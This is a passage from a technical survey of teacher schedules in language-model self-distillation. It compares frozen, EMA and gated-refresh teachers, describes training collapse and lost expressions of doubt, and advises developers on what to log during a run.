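Freezing the teacher limited the damage but didn't prevent it. The student that lost about 41% of its accuracy on AIME 2024, described earlier, had a frozen teacher. Its average entropy fell from 0.378 to 0.248. Showing the untrained model the solution had lowered entropy from 0.385 to 0.218, so the student moved roughly three quarters of the way to the informed model's confidence. This is about what the toy calculation would suggest for a frozen teacher.

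Hübotter and colleagues got a different result on contest programming problems. They ran SDPO with four kinds of teacher and recorded the best and average percentage accuracy up to step 90, with standard errors over three seeds.

| Teacher | Best | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Student's current weights | 36.1 ± 1.6 | 29.8 ± 1.3 |
| Frozen | 48.8 ± 0.7 | 44.4 ± 0.2 |
| EMA, α = 0.01 | 49.3 ± 0.3 | 45.3 ± 0.2 |
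| Trust region, α = 0.01 | 50.6 ± 0.9 | 45.6 ± 0.2 |

Using the student's current weights as the teacher clearly worked worst, and that run eventually diverged. The slowly moving teachers did slightly better than the frozen one. The EMA teacher's half-point lead in best accuracy could easily be chance, but its lead in average accuracy is less likely to be.

One argument for a moving teacher is that it can improve. When the self-teacher wrote its own answers, their accuracy rose during training, and the student finished above the initial teacher's accuracy. However, a run with a frozen teacher came within two points of the best run, perhaps because the student's latest successes still entered the teacher's prompt.

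The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kim and colleagues used an α five times larger, gave their teacher full worked solutions to a wide range of problems, and tested on new competitions. Hübotter and colleagues tested on their training problems, so their comparison would not reveal a loss of accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

### A sweep of refresh intervals

Guo and colleagues tested far more schedules. They trained Qwen3-8B on 1,890 multiple-choice chemistry questions, with 64 responses per step, and tested it on another 210 questions.

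Their teacher has privileged context, which the main text describes only as "feedback context". According to the appendix, this context is a successful response from the same group of rollouts or, if there isn't one, whatever feedback the environment returned. If there is neither, the code skips the response. A successful response never serves as its own solution, which avoids the circular feedback possible in Hübotter and colleagues' version.

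Each schedule ran once, for 100 steps. The table gives test accuracy in percent and the student's entropy at the last step.

| Teacher | Accuracy | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard refresh every step | stopped at step 16 | 0.49 |
| Every 2 steps | 22.5 | 5.23 |
| Every 3 steps | 67.3 | 3.66 |
| Every 4 steps | 65.6 | 4.01 |
| Every 5 steps | 65.3 | 3.55 |
| Every 8 steps | 59.6 | 2.64 |
| Every 10 steps | 66.9 | 0.84 |
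| Every 20 steps | 62.9 | 0.70 |
| Every 50 steps | 75.5 | 0.42 |
| Frozen | 69.7 | 0.17 |
| EMA, α = 0.1 | 64.5 | 2.25 |
| EMA, α = 0.04 | 71.3 | 1.86 |

When Guo and colleagues refreshed the teacher's weights at every step, sequence length passed 8,000 tokens at step 10 and reached 16,908 by step 14, and they ended the run. The 16,908 figure exceeds the combined stated limits on the prompt (2,048 tokens) and the response (8,192). It may include the example in the teacher's prompt, or that run may have had a higher limit. When they refreshed the weights every two steps, the failure came later but just as suddenly. The mean response length rose from 2,555 tokens at step 87 to 6,690 at step 88 and stayed near the limit.

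Guo and colleagues conclude that isolation periods keep training stable, and that the teacher's age matters less. Their main evidence comes from comparing a teacher refreshed every 50 steps with one updated by an EMA with α = 0.04. They chose α using the formula α = 2/(M + 1), with M = 50, so that both teachers would have nearly the same average lag. The hard refresh scored 4.2 points higher and had much lower entropy.

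The sweep is better evidence for avoiding very frequent refreshes than for this general principle. Accuracy doesn't rise steadily with the interval, since refreshing every three steps did better than refreshing every eight or every twenty. With a 50-step interval, only the first refresh could affect the result, because the second came at step 100, as training ended. The 75.5% accuracy therefore shows the effect of a single well-timed refresh in one run. Isolation also can't be all that matters, because the frozen teacher didn't give the best result.

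### A good schedule that failed later

Guo and colleagues extended the chemistry run to 300 steps and tested the student after every step. With a refresh every 50 steps, accuracy peaked at 74.4% at step 187. At step 189 accuracy was zero, and it never recovered. The student had begun to write repetitive text, and the refreshes at steps 200 and 250 copied the broken student into the teacher.

They attribute the collapse to the refresh at step 150. The student's entropy was about 0.98 at that step, well above its average of 0.54 for the run, so the refresh copied an unstable student's weights into the teacher. They call this "state-oblivious collapse" because the refresh schedule doesn't depend on the student's condition.

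The run's best score came 37 steps after the refresh blamed for its collapse, which leaves some doubt that this refresh was the cause. A control experiment gives better evidence. Guo and colleagues froze the teacher in use at step 100 of the 50-step run until step 300, and the student didn't collapse, finishing at 76.5%. Later refreshes therefore appear to have been necessary for the collapse, but the control doesn't show that the one at step 150 was to blame, or that high entropy made it harmful. Skipping only that refresh, or moving it by ten steps, would be a more direct test.

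All three chemistry seeds collapsed between steps 189 and 230, and all three biology seeds between steps 120 and 170. The 100-step sweep ended before any of these collapses, so a developer who had picked its winner would have had no warning.

The EMA teacher with α = 0.04 failed more gradually. Its student peaked at 79.8% and ended at 71.3%, while the student's entropy rose from about 0.7 to 3.0. Each update moves the teacher's weights only 4% of the way toward the student's latest weights, so a briefly bad student can't replace the teacher outright, but the student's drift still enters the teacher at every step.

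### Three conditions for a refresh

Guo and colleagues' alternative is a rule called Consolidation-Gated Teacher Refresh, or CGTR. It copies the student into the teacher at step t only if three conditions hold at once:

t − t_last ≥ 30

mean reward > r_ref + 0.05

longest response / mean response length < 3.2

Here t_last is the step of the previous refresh and r_ref is the mean reward recorded at that refresh. The code computes the reward and the lengths over the last five steps and checks the conditions every five steps. If any condition fails, the teacher stays frozen.

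Under the reward condition, each refresh raises the reward needed for the next one by more than 0.05. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, a run can have at most 19 refreshes. The chemistry run had three, at steps 45, 85 and 130. The reward at the third was 0.844, so the next refresh needed a reward above 0.894, which the student never reached. The teacher stayed frozen for the last 170 steps, during which test accuracy rose from 75.2% to 80.6%.

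This table gives the chemistry results after 300 steps, including versions of the rule with one condition removed.

| Teacher | Final accuracy | Best accuracy | Refreshes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 50 steps | 0.0 | 74.4 | 6 |
| EMA, α = 0.04 | 71.3 | 79.8 | continuous |
| Frozen from the start | 72.5 | 73.8 | 0 |
| Frozen from step 100 | 76.5 | 76.8 | none after step 100 |
| CGTR | 80.6 | 80.9 | 3 |
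| CGTR without the 30-step wait | 73.1 | 76.8 | 12 |
| CGTR without the reward condition | 0.0 | 78.1 | 6 |
| CGTR without the length condition | 77.1 | 79.2 | 4 |

Removing the reward condition did the most harm. That run collapsed at step 218, although its best score nearly matched the others'. Without the length condition, the code refreshed the teacher at step 127, when the length ratio was 3.41. Guo and colleagues attribute the lower final score to this premature refresh. But with the full rule, the code refreshed the teacher at step 130, and three steps seem unlikely to explain the difference in scores.

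The frozen controls show that the rule does more than protect against collapse. It finished 8.1 points above the teacher frozen from the start and 4.1 points above the one frozen from step 100. Each control ran once, and freezing at some other step might have worked better.

CGTR also finished first on three other tasks, with the same settings. The table gives final accuracy, with the best accuracy in parentheses.

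| Task | Every 50 steps | EMA, α = 0.04 | CGTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.0 (56.0) | 47.1 (56.9) | 48.5 (57.3) |
| Physics | 67.0 (70.2) | 66.0 (72.8) | 70.3 (73.5) |
| Tool use | 46.7 (61.2) | 48.1 (64.1) | 53.6 (64.3) |

The biology test has only 50 questions, so CGTR's 1.4-point lead is less than one question. CGTR prevented a complete collapse on biology and tool use but still declined seriously, losing 9 to 11 points from its peak. These tasks had no frozen-teacher controls, so a frozen teacher might have done as well.

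Repeating the chemistry and biology runs with three seeds gave average accuracies of 80.5% and 48.2%, with standard deviations below one point and no collapses. Three runs can't rule out occasional failures, because even a schedule that collapsed 60% of the time would complete three runs without a collapse about 6% of the time. When Guo and colleagues varied each threshold on biology, final accuracy stayed between 46.3% and 48.5% and no run collapsed, so the exact values don't seem critical there.

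### What the conditions can miss

The length condition is meant to detect a few responses becoming very long before the mean length changes. In the run with a teacher refresh every two steps, the ratio of longest to mean length grew for about twelve steps before the mean rose sharply.

Guo and colleagues warn against treating a ratio above the threshold of 3.2 as a sign of collapse on its own. A single long response can push the ratio over the threshold. If 63 responses have 1,000 tokens each and one hits the limit of 8,192, the mean is 1,112 tokens and the ratio of the longest response to the mean is 7.4. Under their rule, such a false alarm only postpones a refresh, which does little harm.

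The ratio also falls again once nearly every response is long. With a mean of 6,690 tokens and a maximum of 8,192, the ratio is only 1.2, so the length condition would allow a refresh from a student that had already failed. The reward condition has to prevent that refresh.

A more serious gap for a developer worried about shortening is that the ratio stays the same if every response loses half its length. The reward condition might not help either, because training reward can hold up while accuracy on new problems falls, as it did in one of Kim and colleagues' runs. CGTR could therefore keep refreshing the teacher from a student that was checking its work less and less. A minimum mean length, or a minimum number of uncertainty markers per response, would address this, but no study has tested either as a condition for refreshing the teacher.

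The reward threshold is also less strict than it looks. Guo and colleagues put the noise in a five-step average at about 0.02 and describe the required gain of 0.05 as two and a half times that. But the rule compares two averages, and the noise in their difference is about 0.028, so the required gain is only 1.8 times the noise. Because the check runs every five steps, there are many opportunities for noise alone to meet the threshold.

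Guo and colleagues describe another diagnostic, which their rule doesn't use. They write that after a good refresh, the KL divergence between teacher and student jumps, then shrinks as the student adapts to its new teacher. After a harmful refresh, the divergence doesn't jump, and entropy gradually rises.

The toy calculation shows how a jump in divergence could mislead. Before a refresh, teacher and student both give "Wait" a probability of 0.10, so the divergence is zero. Afterward, the teacher gives it 0.05 and the forward KL rises to 0.017, counting everything else as one token. The student then adapts and the divergence returns to zero. Each such refresh halves the remaining probability of expressing doubt, even though the rise and fall in divergence looks healthy. A jump shows that the privileged context still changes the new teacher's predictions, but not whether the change is useful.

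### Why responses shrank in one study and grew in another

Updating the teacher quickly shortened responses in Kim and colleagues' experiment but made them grow uncontrollably long in Guo and colleagues'. This may be because a moving teacher amplifies whatever its context encourages, so that worked solutions lead to shorter responses and some other context leads to longer ones.

The entropy figures in the sweep are evidence against this. With a frozen teacher, Guo and colleagues' student ended with an entropy of 0.17, the lowest of any schedule, so their context also made the student more confident. Entropy rose to between 2 and 5 for most of the fastest schedules, but it should have fallen below 0.17 if fast updates merely amplified the context's effect.

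A more likely explanation is that a fast-moving teacher compounds the effect of the context and also removes the pull towards the student's earlier predictions (the lag term described earlier), which would otherwise correct random errors. Suppose one noisy update makes the student 10% less likely to end its response at any given token. A frozen teacher would counteract this error, but a teacher with the student's latest weights has the same error, so it becomes part of the new target. Ten such errors in the same direction would make the average response almost three times as long.

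Which effect dominates would then depend on the setup. Kim and colleagues used a full solution as the context, which greatly shortens that model's responses. Each update averaged over about 2,000 responses, which keeps random errors small, and the EMA teacher lagged the student by 19 steps on average. Guo and colleagues made the context from the student's own answers to multiple-choice questions and used 64 responses per update. In the runs that failed quickly, their teacher was at most one step behind the student. Their students' responses also started fairly short, which left more room to grow than to shrink.

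No experiment has tested this explanation directly. One test would be to repeat the two-step refresh with 2,000 responses per update. If random errors cause the runaway length, it should appear much later or not at all. The commands that took over Wang and colleagues' model, described earlier, show that a loop can also amplify an accidental formatting habit, so there may be no single direction of drift to watch for.

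### The case against freezing

A frozen teacher becomes a worse match for the student as training goes on. Chen and colleagues, who developed DualOPSD, measured this in OPSD with Qwen3-4B and found that the forward KL rose about elevenfold within 100 steps. They also listed the ten vocabulary entries that contributed most to the capped loss at each position, and compared the lists at steps 20 and 100. The average overlap (entries in both lists divided by entries in either) was 0.69. The student and teacher still had much the same disagreements at step 100 as at step 20, because the cap was removing about 56% of the positive part of the loss.

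Their solution is to train the teacher as well. Each step of DualOPSD has two updates:

1. The student writes a response and learns from the teacher, using OPSD's capped loss.
2. The teacher then learns from the updated student, on the same response and without a cap.

A teacher that simply copied the student's predictions would learn to ignore the solution in its prompt. The second update therefore adds back the effect that the solution had on the frozen initial model. Write S(v) for the updated student's probability of token v and P₀ for the initial model's probabilities. The teacher's target is

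target(v) ∝ S(v) · ( P₀(v | solution) / P₀(v) )^β

where β is between 0.5 and 0.8, depending on the size of the model. The table gives average accuracy in percent over three mathematics competitions, with standard deviations over three seeds. "Without correction" means β = 0. The OPSD figures come from step 100 or from a longer run with as much computing as DualOPSD, whichever did better.

| Qwen3 model | Untrained | OPSD | DualOPSD without correction | DualOPSD |
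|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 10.1 ± 0.6 | 8.3 ± 0.9 | 11.6 ± 1.8 |
| 4B | 17.6 ± 1.8 | 22.5 ± 0.8 | 29.8 ± 3.8 | 34.8 ± 1.8 |
| 8B | 18.9 ± 0.6 | 26.7 ± 1.4 | 41.2 ± 1.2 | 42.4 ± 3.3 |

On the two larger models, the gains over OPSD are far too large to be due to chance. On the 8-billion-parameter model, nearly all of the gain comes from letting the teacher's weights follow the student's, since the correction adds only 1.2 points. On the smallest model, training helps only with the correction. Each training step takes about 1.8 times as long as in OPSD.

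The teacher did become a better match. On Qwen3-4B, the forward KL at step 100 was 0.76, compared with 2.04 under OPSD, and the overlap between the lists of disagreements fell to 0.21. The difference between the two copies' formatting, measured from headings, bullets and similar features, also fell from 0.81 to 0.27. Without the correction, the forward KL was even lower, at 0.64, but the solution influenced the teacher's predictions only about half as much.

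It is less clear that freezing the teacher was OPSD's problem. The extremely small caps in these runs could also explain the rising KL. No run used a frozen teacher with no cap, and none used an EMA teacher or an occasional hard refresh, so a much simpler change might have brought some of the same gain. All the models also had thinking mode off. With it on, the two larger models scored around 60% in Kaur and colleagues' competition tests before any training, well above DualOPSD's scores. DualOPSD's responses were about 5,500 tokens longer than the untrained models', so part of its gain may come from recovering longer reasoning that these models can already do.

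The correction also builds the toy calculation's assumption into the method. In the running example, the solution lowers the initial model's probability of "Wait" from 0.20 to 0.04 and raises that of "Therefore" from 0.30 to 0.60. Suppose training has brought the student to 0.10 for "Wait", 0.45 for "Therefore" and 0.45 for everything else. With β = 0.7, the teacher's target for "Wait" is 0.03. If the student reaches 0.03, the target falls again, because the formula applies the same ratio to the student's current probabilities. The longer responses suggest that these repeated reductions didn't dominate in practice, but the student's capped loss may have prevented this. Before using the method on a model that reasons at length, a developer should count uncertainty markers, which Chen and colleagues did not do.

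### Limiting the distance to the target

Another approach leaves the teacher alone and moves the target closer to the student. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Policy Distillation*, do this with a method called TOP-D. Its target at each token is a mixture:

target(v) = α · T(v) + (1 − α) · S(v)

With α = 0.1, the target never differs from the student's current distribution by more than a tenth of the total probability. The code can do this without building the mixture, by replacing the usual score, log( T(v) / S(v) ), with log( α · T(v) / S(v) + 1 − α ), which can't fall below log(1 − α). In the running example, the score for "Wait" changes from −1.61 to −0.08 and the score for "Therefore" from +0.69 to +0.10. A score of −20 becomes −0.11. Mixing the log-probabilities instead would only multiply every score by α, so extreme scores would still dominate.

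Xie and colleagues used a separate, larger teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, with Qwen3-8B-Base as the student. With TOP-D, the student reached 50.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 24.6% for ordinary on-policy distillation and 30.1% for GRPO. TOP-D also reuses each batch of responses for several updates and gives tokens credit for later scores, so the mixture isn't responsible for the whole difference. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student, setting α to 1 made training unstable and lowered final accuracy, while values from 0.1 to 0.3 worked about equally well.

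The mixture limits the size of each step but doesn't change where training ends up. Xie and colleagues prove that if the student reached its target exactly in every round, its distance from the teacher would be multiplied by 1 − α each time. At α = 0.1, about 22 rounds would remove 90% of the gap. With a frozen self-teacher, the student in the toy calculation would still end at 0.10. With a self-teacher that followed the student, the probability would keep falling, but more slowly. TOP-D has not been tested with a self-teacher, and its runs lasted only 200 to 400 steps. It looks useful against unstable updates but doesn't protect against a teacher whose context suppresses doubt.

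Hübotter and colleagues' trust-region teacher, despite the similar name, does change the destination, because the initial teacher always remains part of the blend.

### Choosing a schedule

A frozen teacher is the sensible default for runs of up to about 100 steps. It did nearly as well as the moving teachers in Hübotter and colleagues' test, and it makes failures easier to trace. Because its weights don't change, the effect of its context can't compound through them. If the developer trains only a small set of added weights, as Zhao and colleagues did, the frozen teacher doesn't need a second copy of the model, because switching those weights off restores the teacher. There is no good reason to refresh the teacher at every step or every other step.

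A longer run gives the student time to outgrow its first teacher, so a refresh may be worth the risk if the developer can reliably tell whether the student has improved. Where a program can grade the answers, CGTR's conditions are a good starting point, though basing the reward condition on problems held out from training, preferably of different types, would be safer. With 200 such problems and four responses to each, sampling error in the change between two tests is at most 2.5 points, so a required gain of 5 points is reasonable. The developer can also add a lower limit on response length, and should save the old teacher before every refresh so that the refresh can be undone.

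A long run without a reward shouldn't use hard refreshes on a fixed schedule, because all six of Guo and colleagues' repeated runs with that schedule on chemistry and biology collapsed. A trust-region teacher is a better choice because it can move slightly toward the student while staying tied to the initial model. An EMA with α = 0.01 could be used instead for a few hundred steps, though its drift has no limit.

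Many runs that seem to have no reward could have one. OPSD's training problems come with reference solutions, but its rollouts stop at 1,024 tokens, often before the student reaches an answer that can be graded. Letting the student finish its responses to the held-out problems every 30 steps or so would make it possible to measure accuracy. If accuracy stops rising, the teacher's weights should stay fixed. If it falls while they are frozen, the next change should be to the teacher's context.

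## Watching a run for early signs of collapse

Testing the student on held-out problems every 25 or 30 steps detects most of these failures, but sometimes only after the damage is done. In the chemistry run where Guo and colleagues refreshed the teacher every 50 steps, accuracy fell from its peak to zero within two steps. Measurements of the responses themselves take less compute and can change before accuracy does. They also help identify the failure, which matters because a student that has stopped checking its work needs a different remedy from one whose responses don't end. No single measurement is enough, because the same change can occur in a healthy run and a failing one.

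### What to log

Training rollouts can be measured at every step without generating extra responses. But each batch contains different problems, so length can rise just because a batch is hard. A developer also needs a probe, a fixed set of held-out problems that the student answers every 25 steps, using the prompt and token limit planned for the finished model. Two hundred problems with four responses each would be enough. Running the probe twice before training starts shows how much each measurement varies by chance.

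| Measurement | How to compute it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Average over the probe, and the share of problems solved at least once | Gains on easy problems can hide losses on hard ones |
| Length | Mean and median tokens per response | A few endless responses raise the mean but not the median |
| Truncation | Share of responses that reach the token limit | A higher limit lowers it without curing anything |
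| Uncertainty markers | Count per response, and per 1,000 tokens | Repeated text inflates both |
| Entropy | Average over all tokens, for student and teacher | It can move either way in a failing run |
| Stopping probability | Total probability of all end tokens at each response's last position | The two models may use different end tokens |
| Teacher–student divergence | Exact KL, before any cap | It can shrink smoothly while responses get worse |

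The developer should also run the loop-finding program described earlier, which distinguishes long reasoning from repetition, and read the ten longest and ten shortest responses from each probe. Monitoring has to continue after accuracy peaks. *Learning from the Self-future* reports that accuracy sometimes collapsed after its peak, even with a frozen self-teacher.

### Counting expressions of doubt

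Kim and colleagues count occurrences of ten words: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check". They took the list from earlier work, then tested it on the 9,600 responses mentioned earlier, in which eight models from four families each answered 600 mathematics problems twice. For every passage expressing doubt, GPT-5 identified the phrase of one to three words that signaled it. They ranked the resulting phrases, about 99,000 in all, separately for each family.

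The ten words and their variants generally ranked near the top, but their frequencies differed between model families. "Maybe" accounted for 38% of the signals in the Qwen3 models, while "perhaps" came first in Olmo with 31%. A developer using another model can repeat the ranking on a hundred of its responses and adjust the list before training starts. If the list changed during a run, the counts from before and after the change would not be comparable.

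As a second check, Kim and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to count all expressions of uncertainty, including longer ones such as "I'm not entirely sure", but to ignore mathematical conditions such as "if x = 0". This gave the averages mentioned earlier of 21.4 expressions per response before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after SDPO. These averages changed in the same direction as the word counts, so the model trained with SDPO had not just replaced the listed words with other phrases.

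The judge's numbers are useful for comparing versions of a model but not as absolute levels. Kim and colleagues counted about 180 listed words per response from the untrained DeepSeek model on their 100 selected problems, more than eight times the judge's baseline. Some of the gap may come from the use of different test problems. The judge may also count several nearby words as one expression, or miss many of the words in a long response. A developer who uses a judge should keep the same judge model and prompt for the whole run.

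### Separating lost doubt from general shortening

If responses become half as long, they will usually contain fewer markers even if nothing else changes. Kim and colleagues tried to rule out shorter length as the explanation by comparing the markers with the rest of the vocabulary. For every word in the untrained model's responses, they measured how much its average count per response changed after training. After SDPO, the counts for the markers fell by about 12 on average in both models tested, while the average change across the whole vocabulary was within 1 of zero.

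This comparison can't establish their conclusion that training specifically targets expressions of doubt, because most words in a vocabulary are rare and a rare word's count can't fall by much. Suppose a model's responses shrink from 10,000 words to 5,000 with the same mix of words. "The" might fall from 500 uses to 250, "wait" from 24 to 12 and a typical rare word from 0.1 to 0.05. The count of "wait" then falls 240 times as much as the rare word's, although expressions of doubt make up the same share of the text as before.

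A fairer comparison is between the usage rates of words that were about equally common at the start of training. If "wait" falls from 2.4 to 1.2 uses per 1,000 words while similarly common words hold steady, the student has lost expressions of doubt in particular. The comparison words should be unrelated to doubt and ideally chosen before training.

The basic measure is the number of backtracking words per 1,000 tokens, alongside their total. In Kaur and colleagues' five trained models, this rate barely changed, so most of the drop in the total came from shorter responses. The shortening could still be harmful, because a response half as long with the same rate has half as many points where the model might catch a mistake.

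The marker rate is also biased in models that finish with a polished write-up, which contains few markers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with extra context, the write-up was about 640 tokens long, which is 5% of an average unguided response of 13,054 tokens but would be a third of a response of 1,873. The shorter response would have a lower marker rate even if the reasoning expressed doubt as often as before. Counting markers only within the reasoning avoids this bias.

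The marker rate also depends on how it is averaged. Suppose 99 responses have 1,000 tokens and 10 markers each, and one has 30,000 tokens and repeats "wait" 3,000 times. Dividing total markers by total tokens gives about 31 per 1,000, while the median response has 10 per 1,000. Logging both numbers makes such a loop obvious.

### Why entropy alone misleads

Average entropy is a popular warning sign because the training code can compute it at every step, but across these studies it is a poor guide to whether training is going well. A developer might expect entropy to fall as a student expresses less uncertainty, and it did in one of Kim and colleagues' models.

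| Run | Entropy at start | Entropy at end | What happened to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.378 | 0.248 | Large loss on AIME 2024 |
| GRPO, same model | 0.378 | 0.401 | Small gain |
| SDPO, Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 0.100 | 0.099 | 25% to 23% on AIME 2024 |
| GRPO, same model | 0.100 | 0.291 | Large gain |
| EMA teacher, chemistry | about 0.7 | 3.0 | Peak of 79.8%, then down to 71.3% |

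In the third row, entropy barely changed, so an alarm based on it would not have gone off. Yet responses on AMC 2023 became about half as long, and on AIME 2024 the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts fell more than average accuracy did. The last two rows show a worse problem with such an alarm, because entropy rose both in a run that was improving and in one that was drifting.

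Entropy was only loosely related to accuracy in Guo and colleagues' final results. In biology, the student with an EMA teacher ended with an entropy of 3.52 and the one trained with their refresh rule ended with 0.20, although the two had almost the same accuracy. The biology run that collapsed ended with an entropy of zero. Guo and colleagues call entropy alone an unreliable signal because it can be high during useful exploration and low under excessive regularization.

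Average entropy also depends on the text, not just the model. Once a response starts to loop, each token is easy to predict, so entropy falls even though the student hasn't become more sure of any mathematics. To separate these effects, the developer can save a few hundred responses from the model before training and measure every checkpoint's entropy on them. If entropy falls on new responses but not on the saved ones, the student is writing more predictable text. If it also falls on the saved ones, the student has become more confident at the same points in the same arguments, which looks more like a loss of doubt.

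### When responses grow instead

Runaway length can occur even with a fixed teacher and no privileged context. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (October 2026) studies a fixed external teacher, Qwen3-4B, and a smaller student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with a training limit of 8,192 tokens. These are the results on three years of AIME problems.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean length | Truncated | Severe repetition |
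|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

Accuracy improved, so a developer watching only that number would have recorded a success. The loss curve would not have revealed the problem either, since it settled as smoothly as in a successful run. The student was learning to produce bad text that the teacher scored highly.

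The problem was visible before training. The researchers ranked the untrained student's responses by the average score per token that the teacher gave them, then divided them into ten equal groups. In the successful run, the higher-scoring groups contained shorter and more accurate responses. In the failing run, they contained longer, more repetitive and more often truncated responses, although the teacher hardly ever wrote such text. This ranking needs only one teacher pass over saved rollouts and can be added to the audit described earlier.

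One remedy is to mask every response that reaches the token limit, so that it doesn't contribute to the loss. With the mask, the student began to degenerate but recovered, and its average over four competitions rose from 10.16% to 13.24%. With two larger teachers, the gains were 0.51 and 2.58 points. Some individual scores fell with the 8-billion-parameter teacher, but by only one or two responses out of 120. The mask is wasteful because only about 10% of the sampled responses still contributed to the loss. A developer who measures length after masking can also miss the problem, so truncation statistics should include the masked responses.

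Fine-tuning the student on good responses before distillation worked better. That student never developed the fault and averaged 16.38%, though it was also a stronger model when distillation began.

### Models that can't agree on how to stop

A simpler cause may explain part of that collapse. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* found that the same two models end their responses with different tokens. The base student uses a token that marks the end of a document, while the teacher, trained for conversation, uses one that marks the end of a turn. When the student ends a response with its own token, the teacher gives that token a low probability, and the update makes stopping less likely. The student gives the teacher's token a probability of around one in a hundred billion, so it almost never samples that token and doesn't learn to use it instead.

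For example, suppose the student gives its own end token a probability of 0.80, while the teacher gives that token 0.001 and its own end token 0.90. The score for stopping is log(0.001 / 0.80), or −6.7, although the teacher is more likely than the student to stop there. Adding up each model's end-token probabilities before taking the ratio removes this penalty and gives a score of log(0.901 / 0.80), or +0.12.

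In the experiment, the student's probability for its own end token at the last position fell from roughly 0.8 to almost zero as responses grew longer. Setting the generation software to accept either end token made almost no difference, because it left the training signal unchanged. Treating the tokens as one stopping action in the loss greatly reduced the growth in Qwen3, Llama and Gemma models. The developer has to log the probabilities to detect the mismatch, because the settings files don't reliably show it. The two Gemma models, for example, list the same end tokens but prefer different ones.

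A self-teacher that starts from the student's weights is less likely to have this problem, but a different chat template could still introduce it. Fixing the end tokens is not always enough. In another run, the student, an early checkpoint of K2-Horizon-7B, learned to stop the way its teacher did, but its responses grew longer again late in training.

### Masks on end tokens and a pull towards the start

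*SimpleOPD* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar late return of the problem in much larger models. The teacher, SU-01, writes mathematical proofs and can reason for more than 100,000 tokens, while training cut off most students' responses at 32,000 tokens or fewer. Ordinary distillation made responses longer, more repetitive and more often truncated. In one case, the model reached the correct answer and then repeated the same self-check 972 times.

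The first change removed the teacher's scores on the tokens that end the reasoning and the response. This delayed the problem, but truncation rose sharply again later in training. The second change added a penalty, with a coefficient of 0.5, on the KL divergence between the student and its initial version, and truncation fell to nearly zero. These are the scores for one student, Intern-S2-Preview.

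| Version | ProofBench | AnswerBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.7 | 76.0 | 88.3 |
| End tokens masked | 38.1 | 77.6 | 95.0 |
| Reference penalty | 38.5 | 79.1 | 95.8 |
| Both | 44.5 | 80.1 | 95.0 |

The table has no row for distillation without either change, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the changes added. He and colleagues also chose each checkpoint by its scores on two of these benchmarks, AnswerBench and AIME. The effect on truncation is stronger evidence for the penalty than the accuracy scores are.

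The size of the penalty probably matters. *Gains and Collapse* used a coefficient of 0.001, five hundred times smaller, and its student collapsed anyway. The models and data differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison. For another student, GLM-4.7-Flash, He and colleagues tried coefficients of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.2, which raised the ProofBench score from 30.8 to 37.2, 39.7 and 38.0 respectively. The differences between those three scores are too small to identify a best coefficient.

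In self-distillation, the penalty would act like the lag term described earlier. It should make the model less likely to stop producing "wait" or the end token, but it would also hinder useful changes.

### When more doubt is worse

*When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to be cautious about a rising count of uncertainty markers, even for a developer who has seen doubt disappear. The paper compares ordinary on-policy distillation from a fixed external teacher with a version that trains on frozen rollouts, sampled once from the untrained student. The frozen version did better in 14 of 17 pairs of models, by up to 13 points at the last step.

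They logged how often thirteen words occurred per 1,000 characters. Their list shares only "wait", "hmm", "actually" and "alternatively" with Kim and colleagues' list, and it includes everyday words such as "but", "no" and "well". In the on-policy runs they plotted, the rate rose above the teacher's. Imitating a teacher that expresses doubt more often can't explain the rise beyond the teacher's level. The rate in the frozen rollouts stayed the same only because the text never changed, so a developer who trains on frozen rollouts needs a probe to see what the current student writes.

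Zhao, Fu and colleagues print three pairs of responses. The rates per 1,000 tokens below follow from their counts.

| Problem | Rollout | Tokens | Listed words | Per 1,000 tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds digit of a sum | Frozen | 5,688 | 36 | 6.3 | Correct |
| Hundreds digit of a sum | On-policy | 16,384 | 80 | 4.9 | No answer |
| Equation with fractions | Frozen | 2,228 | 10 | 4.5 | Correct |
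| Equation with fractions | On-policy | 9,016 | 117 | 13.0 | Correct |
| Garbled algebra question | Frozen | 308 | 0 | 0 | Unjustified answer |
| Garbled algebra question | On-policy | 4,096 | 87 | 21.2 | No answer |

In the first problem, the on-policy student finds the correct digit, 2, less than halfway through its response, then alternates between 2 and 3 until it runs out of tokens. The number of doubt words more than doubles while their rate falls, so both measures are needed to describe the change.

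The third problem calls for a constant, but the expression depends on x, so doubt is appropriate. The frozen response expresses no doubt and adds two made-up values. The on-policy response points out the difficulty but keeps restating it. Three hand-picked examples can't show how common these behaviors are, but they show why it is useful to measure how often doubt leads to a correction. A developer can estimate this by sampling 50 markers of doubt at random from each probe and checking whether the next few sentences test or change anything.

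These runs are another reason to interpret entropy with caution. In at least six of the eight reasoning pairs with logs, on-policy responses were longer than the frozen ones even though the student's next-token entropy on them was lower.

### From symptom to response

The table lists combinations of changes because most single changes are ambiguous. The confirming check should normally come before the response, but if the student is already producing broken text, the run should stop before the check.

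| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming check | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length falls, marker rate and accuracy hold | Less padding | Test hard problems at the full token limit | Continue |
| Marker rate and held-out accuracy fall | The teacher's context suppresses doubt | Score saved rollouts with and without the solution | Return to an earlier checkpoint and show the teacher less |
| Training reward rises, held-out accuracy falls | The student is adapting to a narrow set of problems | Test other problem types | Stop and broaden the training data |
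| Length grows, stopping probability falls | Teacher and student use different end tokens | Compare each end token's probability in both models | Treat the end tokens as one action in the loss |
| Repetition grows under a capped loss | The cap reverses the correction | Compare capped and exact gradients where phrases repeat | Scale whole positions instead |
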